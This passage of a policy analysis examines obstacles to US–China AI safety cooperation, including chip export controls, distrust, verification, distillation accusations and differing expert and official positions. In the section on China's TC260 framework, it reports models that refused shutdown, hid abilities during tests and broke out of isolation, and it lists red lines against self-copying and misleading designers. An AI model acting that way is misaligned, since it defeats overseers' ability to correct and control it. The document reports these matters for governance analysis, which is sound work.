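The test has weaknesses, though. The US may have softened or delayed the controls to protect its relationship with China. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. The November rule had also done little harm yet when the leaders met, because existing suppliers still had three months to get licences.

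The governments have not kept the subjects apart in practice either. Global Times reported that the September session was part of the trade consultations. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses over chips or tariffs, the AI dialogue could lose the officials and meetings it depends on. A separate channel, staffed by people who do not negotiate tariffs, would be safer.

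### How distrust differs from a lack of verification

Distrust is the belief, before any inspection, that the other side will cheat or exploit the talks. Verification produces evidence that can change that belief, but if verification is weak, each side will still rely mostly on what it believed at the start.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a probability *p* that China is keeping an agreement, and that inspectors would catch a cheat with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, Washington's estimate of Chinese compliance should rise to

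p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

In a hypothetical case, Washington starts with a 40% estimate that Beijing is complying, and inspections catch half of all cheating. A clean inspection raises the estimate to 57%, above the 50% needed for restraint in the game where both sides prefer a shared pause. If Washington starts at 20%, the same result raises its estimate to only 33%, and it keeps racing. To reach 50%, it would need inspections that catch at least three-quarters of cheating, compared with a third if it had started at 40%. Distrust and poor inspections each make the other more damaging, but a large improvement in either trust or inspections can make up for weakness in the other.

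Real inspectors also find ambiguous things, such as an unexplained power line, which a suspicious government will read as signs of guilt. More thorough inspections would only add to the fear, central to Coe and Vaynman's argument, that inspectors will learn too much.

### Hacking and copying

The US and Chinese governments have each accused the other of hacking. In February 2024 American security agencies announced that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks. The hackers had kept their access for at least five years in some cases, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denied the accusation. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

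The quarrel now involves AI as well. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models. Because anyone can download many of those models, an attack that uses one is weak evidence that the Chinese state was behind it. The incident channel would still have to handle questions about who was responsible. If Beijing warned that a runaway AI system was attacking American networks, Washington would have to decide quickly whether the attack was an accident or Beijing was making an excuse for a deliberate one.

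The most detailed AI accusation concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and got around regional bans through a grey market of intermediaries called transfer stations. Moonshot allegedly used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that came close to the American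 frontier in July.

The agencies describe in detail which models the companies copied and how, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations. The agencies' case against the Chinese government is weaker. They allege "likely awareness", which is a much lesser charge than ordering the copying, and the advisory gives little public evidence even for that. At least one date in the advisory is also puzzling. The agencies put DeepSeek's activity between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of the models it copied includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. This discrepancy does not refute the broader charge, but it gives a sceptical reader in Beijing a reason to doubt the advisory.

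China's foreign ministry rejected the claims the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed Chinese progress to "technological self-reliance", and the ministry told Washington to avoid unfounded accusations and smears, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. Chinese officials may have responded differently in private, since Reuters reported in November that they had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though the American companies' terms forbid using it to build competitors.

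The quarrel did not stop the September talks, and the ministry even asked for more cooperation in its denial. But it could make it harder to exchange testing methods. American companies may fear that anything they show Chinese experts will end up in a rival product. Chinese experts also have a new reason for caution, because the three agencies advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A Chinese laboratory that tested an American model through an ordinary account could not be sure it was seeing the model's normal behaviour.

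### Trackers in the chips

Chinese suspicion of American hardware became public on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in its H20 chip. Backdoors are hidden features that would let outsiders track or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, then warned that a backdoor could let someone shut the chips down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

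Nobody has published evidence that they do. But the Chinese officials' general suspicion has precedents. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked described American agents intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and planting surveillance tools in it. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

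Congress may soon require location checks on exported advanced chips through the Chip Security Act, one of the three measures bound for the defence bill. The government could verify where the chips are through inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. The American chip industry's trade association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats location checks as a leading proposal for combating large-scale smuggling.

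Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the act a House committee passed in March provides for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. An owner who knew the audit date could move smuggled chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound and would apply equally to a treaty.

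A chip can report its location without having a kill switch. Still, if the act becomes law, Chinese buyers who suspect that their American chips help Washington locate them may be right. Researchers hope to use the same technology to verify an AI agreement, but if Chinese officials first encounter it as an American tool for catching Chinese companies, they will probably be less willing to accept it later as a neutral one. Joint design, with each side free to take the device apart, might overcome some of that resistance.

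### Promises that one side thinks the other broke

The closest precedent for an AI agreement without inspections is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and Barack Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. Security companies noticed fewer Chinese intrusions for a time. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and China denied it. The agreement had no body to settle the dispute, so Americans who already distrusted China had another reason to distrust it.

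Chinese officials have similar grievances. In May 2025 the two governments announced a tariff truce in Geneva. The next day, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules. China accused Washington of undermining the truce, and later that month Trump accused China of violating it.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in November 2026. The foreign ministry complained that the rule on rented computing ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", and the commerce ministry called it a departure from the leaders' consensus. Neither spokesperson identified a promise that the rule had broken. No American commitment to freeze chip controls appears in the published accounts of the year's summits, so Washington can reasonably deny having broken one. But vague agreements make such disputes likely. If the two sides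 never write down what counts as an incident for the incident channel, the first late warning could start another argument about what they had agreed.

### Where each obstacle matters

| Agreement | Effect of chip controls | Effect of distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Very small so far | Does not prevent it, but could make a warning hard to believe |
| Statement of principle | Very small so far | Small, because neither side has to rely on the other |
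| Exchange of testing methods | Moderate if it involves restricted models or companies | Large |
| Verified limits | Large, mostly as a bargaining issue | Large |
| Worldwide treaty on red lines | Small unless it limits development | Small for a declaration, large for a binding ban |

Distrust is probably a real obstacle to exchanging testing methods. If each government believed that the other would use shared tests only for safety, they could begin with the methods that both already have. Export controls would get in the way mainly when an exchange involved the models themselves. In June 2026 Washington used its export powers to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It later relaxed the order for Fable, but in July it was still limiting Mythos to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the industry analyst Paul Triolo's judgement that giving Chinese institutions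 access to the latest American models is now "politically radioactive". They would leave such access off the agenda, but experts could still compare tests that each side runs at home.

The argument for keeping AI safety talks separate from export controls is much weaker for verified limits than for the present dialogue. The two countries can exchange best practices without making concessions, but a binding limit would require them from both sides, and China would almost certainly raise the issue of chips. Washington would be demanding a cap on Chinese computing while also trying to reduce it through export controls.

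Even so, lifting the controls with everything else unchanged would not clearly make verified limits more likely. It would remove a Chinese grievance but also weaken China's incentive to settle. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal once it concludes that the US advantage in computing power will keep it behind, and unrestricted access to Blackwell chips would delay that. The United States would also give up its most valuable concession before negotiations began. Easing the controls in stages, with new chips going only to registered data centres that admit inspectors, would give both sides more reason to sign.

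Removing distrust would help more, but only if both governments already preferred a shared pause to winning. If they did, trusting each other to hold back could be enough for an agreement, even with mediocre inspections.

The controls also make it harder to count the world's chips. Some chips in China were smuggled in, and their owners would risk American sanctions by registering them. The harder Washington pursues smugglers, the more reason these owners have to keep their chips hidden. As Chinese factories replace foreign suppliers, inspectors would also need access to those factories as well as to TSMC. A treaty would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date, and Congress would have to tolerate it.

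## Do officials in Washington and Beijing want what their experts want?

Most of the detailed plans for inspections, pauses and chip amnesties come from researchers who have no power to sign an agreement. The officials who do have that power now name many of the same dangers but have accepted few of the limits that the more ambitious researchers propose. The experts are also divided. Many of those who follow the two governments most closely want only modest steps, some of which the governments have already taken.

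| Group | Dangers they stress | Limits they would accept | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese experts | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, accidents mistaken for attacks | From incident warnings to international red lines | None, though some help write official standards |
| Chinese officials | Loss of control, misuse, political content, dependence on foreign technology | Human control in principle, and standards for Chinese companies | Xi can commit the state |
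| US experts | Loss of control, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens | From comparing tests to a verified halt | None |
| US officials | Non-state actors, runaway agents | Incident warnings, and human involvement in military decisions | Trump can make political promises, but a treaty needs the Senate |

### Chinese scientists ask for more than Chinese strategists

In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Diplomats call this kind of unofficial dialogue Track 2, because the people in the room cannot commit a government. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

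1. Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. Take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

All five restrict what the AI system does, so a government could respect them all and still use AI to watch its population. The scientists called the list incomplete and planned to add to it.

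Under the scientists' ambitious enforcement plan, each government would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. The scientists also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a demand that *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) also quotes from the group's 2023 statement. A government that accepted the plan would let foreigners judge its laws, and its companies could lose exports if they judged those laws inadequate.

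Two years later, around the Beijing summit in May 2026, Chinese foreign policy scholars were asking for much less. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter AI Safety in China summarises what several of them published that week.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, worries about attacks by non-state actors and about AI malfunctions that the other side might mistake for a deliberate attack. Xiao calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and says the two countries should instead compare safety tests, agree on terms, rehearse AI emergencies and set up a way to communicate about incidents.

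Sun Chenghao, from the same centre, proposes extending the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, and working out in practical detail how to assess and control the risks. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the governments would have to agree on which uses to ban.

Cai Cuihong, who helps run an AI governance centre at Fudan University, attaches the most conditions. She says that any exchange must be mutual and that China would not accept being "folded passively into" rules that Washington had written alone. She thinks the talks should stick to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. She also says that neither side should use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and that poorer countries must have a say in the global rules. Washington's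 November rule on rented computing is hard to reconcile with her condition on cloud services.

None of these proposals includes a cap on training runs or a role for foreign inspectors. The scholars' profession probably explains part of the difference from the IDAIS scientists, who were describing what safety would require. Xiao, Sun and Cai, writing in the week of a summit, were describing what two wary governments might agree to.

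Some Chinese scientists still sound as alarmed as any in the West. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence from posing catastrophic risk. MIRI drafted the treaty to halt dangerous AI progress, and its memo collects encouraging statements, so it is not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion.

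Zeng also helps lead CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, but that role may not give Zeng much influence over diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a newer organisation, WAIO, will replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

AI Safety in China says that the scholars' views are not official policy, though they help to shape the domestic debate. Some experts are former officials, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. People like Fu can carry messages between the governments but cannot make promises for Beijing.

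### Chinese officials name the dangers but promise little abroad

Six months after the scientists met in Beijing, similar fears appeared in an official Chinese document. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework's drafters could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

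Version 2.0, which followed a year later, covers nearly 30 risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft it, along with research laboratories and universities. The drafters worried that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and proposed keeping sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data. They wanted to guard against loss of control by leaving final decisions to humans and adding "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. They also warned that criminals could turn open-source models into malicious ones, but called for little beyond better assessment. China's AI companies depend heavily on open-source models, which may explain why the drafters did not propose more.

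Framework 2.0 is not binding, but TC260 can quickly turn guidance into technical standards. Ten days after publishing the framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its purpose and the scale of its use. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers, and is not preparation for any particular international agreement. They add that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules is still to control political content.

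TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. The committee now sees signs that AI is improving itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether its development could exceed human control. The framework describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolation and into outside systems. The committee also wants China to study "consensus" rules for catastrophic AI risks. This is an opening for an agreement with other countries, but studying rules is far short of accepting them, and the sentence that proposes the study also makes innovation the first priority.

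Another passage lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A Chinese negotiator could therefore raise American chip controls in a safety dialogue and stay well within Beijing's definition of safety.

China's regulators have begun to apply some of these ideas at home. In May 2026 they issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Straits Times notes that China's standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but that Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

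In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi himself called for a global governance framework based on consensus, with technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese account cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he said at the White House in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In Shenzhen in November, he asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Xinhua's account lists this request after cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and telecoms fraud, and includes no specific limit that Xi would accept or wanted Trump to accept.

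The same day, Xi told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that AI was one of "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged its members to use more of it, as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports. That is consistent with the call for human control if Xi believes that China can have both growth and control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers with that view have good reason to support emergency switches but much less reason to stop training larger models.

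Other Chinese officials are worried about American AI in particular. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Joint action against terrorists would not address that concern, because the danger Chen described comes from the United States.

Only the top leadership can settle such differences and commit the Chinese state. TC260 can shape what Chinese developers do, but it can't accept a limit on training in exchange for an American one.

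### Trump rejects regulation while Bessent looks for a short list

Trump's public position is far from that of his country's worried experts. On the day he received Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said during the visit that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

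In Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but admitted it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he then told the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In Anadolu's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), the regulation he opposed is "globalist" instead of "robust".

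The difference matters for an agreement with China. If Trump opposes all robust regulation, he has ruled out verified limits, whoever proposes them. If he opposes only globalist regulation, he has ruled out a UN body or a worldwide treaty, but he might still make a private bargain with Xi. In both versions he also rejected anything that would "control" or "stifle" AI, so he would have to be able to present any such bargain as doing neither.

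When Trump met Xi later that day, he nonetheless called for the two countries to cooperate on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The account mentions no agreed safety mechanism.

Bessent has pursued a narrower aim. In May he said the talks would try to stop powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. His agenda has since grown to include runaway agents, testing methods and human judgement in command, but nothing on it would restrict which models American companies can train. Trump can also dismiss him at any time, and his plans are worth little to Beijing if Trump does not back them.

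### American experts disagree about how much to ask for

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment makes one of the more modest proposals. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks and how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he thinks neither side should explain how it tries to make models reveal sensitive information, or share specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. He rejects any trade of chips for safety promises, and calls a grand bargain that ends the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

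Some American experts think talks with China are useful even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking lets Washington see how China is developing AI. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes her warning that without dialogue Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument might persuade sceptical American officials, but it would confirm suspicions that some Chinese officials already have about American motives.

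Others focus on loss of control. In April 2026 three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, presented their ideas on the subject in Shanghai and Beijing, and came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They say in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they did not represent the government, although Kelly had worked for the National Security Council and Beall for the Pentagon. Kelly presented a method for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping control. A team at the Institute for Security and Technology had adapted it from the way intelligence agencies look for warnings of a crisis. The method could help whoever decides what the incident channel should report.

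The more ambitious proposals range from IFP's preparations for future limits to MIRI's halt, with McGuire's constraints on both countries and Plan A's shared ceiling in between. American experts therefore have no common programme for officials to adopt. Singer and MIRI both take extreme risks seriously, but a negotiator who followed Singer's advice would reject MIRI's treaty.

*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain why officials prefer the more modest options. It describes both governments as wanting the best commercial models while fearing the security threats those models could create. Unlike researchers, who can concentrate on security, presidents are responsible for both security and commercial success.

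### What the two countries' documents have in common

The most systematic comparison of the two sides relies on written policies instead of speeches. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people.

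They read the documents line by line in the original languages, picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers then independently rated the overlap in each category. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

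| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing, liability, pilot schemes |

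American and Chinese documents overlapped most on ordinary product safety, and less consistently on the dangers that matter most for a catastrophic-risk agreement. Both sides mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a Chinese standard that mentioned them in early 2024 no longer did in a later draft. When a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, it classed that advice as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents also discussed AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control much more extensively than Chinese documents did.

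There is only weak overlap on controls on data and computing. This makes agreement on verified limits less likely, since a cap on training runs is a control on computing. The overlap is stronger on model evaluations, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss those first, along with ways to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Bessent's list is close to this advice, although nothing shows that he took it from them.

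The study has important weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how consistently they had sorted the passages. Companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents, and companies do not decide what Beijing will sign. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since cancelled. That order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, so Washington once had a mild version of the registration that the IDAIS scientists wanted.

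The official positions have since moved in opposite directions. In early 2024, only the American documents discussed loss of control at length. By November 2026, China's TC260 had published three frameworks that discuss it, while the American president was promising to block strong regulation. A repeat of the study would probably find more agreement than in 2024 about the danger, but not about the limits.

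The word "surveillance" does not appear in the paper, and none of its categories covers a state's monitoring of its population. The nearest is privacy, the only risk with weak overlap. That category covers the *unauthorised* use or disclosure of personal information in an AI system's inputs or outputs, which excludes monitoring that a government has authorised, so the weak rating does not prove that the surveillance dispute divides the two governments. The paper discusses only the strong and moderate overlaps in detail and does not explain the rating for privacy, though it notes that American documents put more emphasis on technology that protects privacy.

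The paper is therefore poor evidence on whether surveillance is the real obstacle. It does show that researchers looking for promising subjects could find many that don't involve the dispute.

### Do officials follow the experts?

Supporters of unofficial dialogue believe that scientists first agree on a danger, advisers then carry the idea into government, and leaders eventually sign an agreement. A sceptic would answer that experts can agree easily because their agreement binds nobody. The IDAIS scientists did not have to close a laboratory, explain an audit to a parliament or worry about losing the AI race.

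The 2024 nuclear statement is the best available test because it followed unofficial talks and then a promise between leaders. R. David Edelman, who appears in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), had spent seven years by 2026 in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security. That dialogue therefore began about four years before the governments agreed to hold their own. Henry Kissinger discussed AI risks with Xi in 2023. That November, Biden and Xi promised official talks, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a modest result. The nuclear statement came a year later, after the Geneva session.

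The order of events fits the idea that experts led, but doesn't prove it. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva session with producing the nuclear statement, while Singer thinks that session failed to make meaningful progress. Neither traces the statement's wording to an unofficial meeting. The American side also had its own reasons for wanting the statement. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new development in 2024 was Xi saying something similar in public.

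The statement's content supports the sceptic's view. Eight months earlier, the IDAIS scientists had proposed five red lines, registration, international audits and a large increase in safety spending. The leaders adopted none of these and chose a promise that required very little of them. Unofficial talks may well have made that promise easier to reach, but they did not persuade either government to accept a demanding one.

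Experts seem to have had more influence on which dangers officials recognise. Self-copying and power-seeking were on the IDAIS list in March 2024 and in TC260's framework that September. The framework's 2026 version includes deceiving evaluators and self-improvement, which were also on the list. TC260 could have taken these ideas from the international research literature, but experts in China clearly have a route to officials, since academics and company researchers help to draft the frameworks.

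In May 2026, Xiao and Cai both asked for a way to communicate about AI incidents, and in September the two governments agreed on one, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. This looks like another success for the experts, but officials could instead have influenced what the experts asked for. Scholars who write during a summit may already know what officials are prepared to discuss, and Chinese scholars have particular reason to keep close to it. The Phoenix commentator Lü Ningsi also believed that the arrangement for reporting incidents was an American proposal.

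So both accounts are partly right. Experts can supply the vocabulary and technical details for a deal that officials already think would require them to give up little. There is no good example yet of experts persuading Washington and Beijing to accept a limit that would slow their own companies.

If officials in both capitals adopted the views of Xiao, Cai and Singer and nothing else changed, an exchange of testing methods would become more likely, though Bessent already says he wants one. Verified limits would be hardly any more likely, because none of the three proposes them. If the officials adopted the views of IDAIS or MIRI instead, verified limits would become clearly more likely, even with the inspection technology unfinished. The gap that matters most for a demanding agreement is therefore between the officials and the most worried experts, and none of the disagreements between them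 is about surveillance.

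## Does the surveillance dispute make the other obstacles worse?

Even if surveillance never comes up in the talks, it could still obstruct them. Leaving it out of the text would avoid an argument over wording, but would not change what either government expects from the other. Americans who fear what the Chinese state would do with superintelligence would still fear it, and may therefore be less willing to risk their lead, sell chips to China or rely on Chinese assurances.

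### The fear of an autocracy that wins

Dario Amodei made the fullest version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse an order, and Amodei warned that AI could remove this limit on their power. A powerful system might break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. A state that also had AI propaganda and swarms of armed drones would be extremely hard to overthrow.

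Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat of this kind, ahead of democracies with strong AI, non-democratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies like his own. China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI against Uyghurs. He says this is why he so often writes that the Party must not take the lead in AI. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so a country that got ahead might keep widening its lead.

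In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, so China could not join until it changed how it governs. This is probably the clearest case of a prominent American making cooperation on catastrophic risks depend on how a government uses surveillance.

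The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that risks on the scale Amodei describes need rules that cover more than a single coalition, with checks that work between rivals who don't trust each other. By September, Amodei's plan had moved some way in that direction. Its last step is for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with verification.

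### What the fear does to the payoffs

This fear could change the game in which both governments prefer a shared pause. In that game, Washington got 1 point if it held back while China raced. If Washington came to believe that a Chinese victory would bring a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship with power well beyond China, that payoff would fall to −3.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
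| US restrains | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If *p* is again the probability that China will restrain itself, restraint is now worth, on average,

4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

while racing is still worth 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 6p is more than 5, which means that Washington must be at least 83% sure of China, up from 50%. At 60%, restraint now yields 1.2 and racing 2.6, so a government that would once have paused races instead.

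Surveillance accounts for only part of that change. Washington would also dread a Chinese victory because of China's army and its claim to Taiwan, and the stronger those other fears are, the less difference surveillance makes. If L is the payoff for holding back alone, the required probability is (2 − L)/(3 − L). Suppose the military fears alone lower L from 1 to −1, which raises the required probability from 50% to 75%. If the fear of AI-enabled repression then lowers L by another two points, to −3, the required probability rises by only about eight percentage points more.

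The same fear can also favour a deal. China might win if both countries race, so a government that fears a Chinese victory should expect less than 2 points from that outcome. If that payoff also fell by four points, to −2, the threshold would return to 50%. The payoff would fall that far only if Washington thought it was nearly as likely to lose by racing as by holding back alone, and most American leaders expect to win. The fear of Chinese autocracy therefore hurts the chances of a deal most when Americans are confident of their lead.

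Under an agreement with good monitoring, American fear of a Chinese lead might even help. In Gan's model, the leader's threat to restart after discovering cheating has to be believable. The more Washington fears a Chinese lead, the more believable that threat is. China's temptation to cheat depends on its own payoffs, which American fears do not change. But a frightened government might insist on more monitoring than either country would pay for.

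### Is Chinese repression a danger to other countries?

Some of Amodei's critics doubt that China's treatment of its own people makes a Chinese lead in AI dangerous to everyone else. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, first published in Current Affairs, points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's AI, which makes their repression a strange reason to develop weapons for the American government. The essay also blames the arms race partly on a childish view of the world as a battle between democracies and autocracies.

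In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not give a country military dominance without the factories, energy and alliances to go with it.

Amodei has a partial answer. His company, Anthropic, argues that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, so the repression does not stay inside China. He also argues that a country with powerful AI could defeat any country without it, but that argument is about military power and would apply even if China did not surveil its citizens.

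Beijing also has reasons to fear losing. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggests that people might no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Party leader who took this for American policy would see holding back alone as a threat to the Party's survival. China's payoff for holding back alone might then fall to −3 as well, and each government would have to be at least 83% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

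Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's September essay as a sign of American policy, calling it "further proof" that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted cooperation while trying to cut China off from chips, computing power and models. Both complaints are about containment, and China would have them even if Amodei had never mentioned its surveillance.

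People can also fear a rival's lead when the rival is not a surveillance state. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match Liu's own specialist skills within a year. Liu says other companies would build it anyway, so Liu keeps working on it, and especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu describes the danger as a few companies keeping the best systems for a tiny minority.

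The argument's wording could do harm even where its reasoning does not. A freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), says it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study did not look at political leaders, and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. But Amodei does not speak for the American government, and the same words from a president might have had more effect.

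### How much time would a slowdown need?

People who fear a Chinese victory still disagree about whether to seek a deal, partly because they disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei suggests that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic hopes the United States can build a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects safety talks with China to go best from that position. If a year or two is enough, that lead would let American companies slow down without relying on Beijing.

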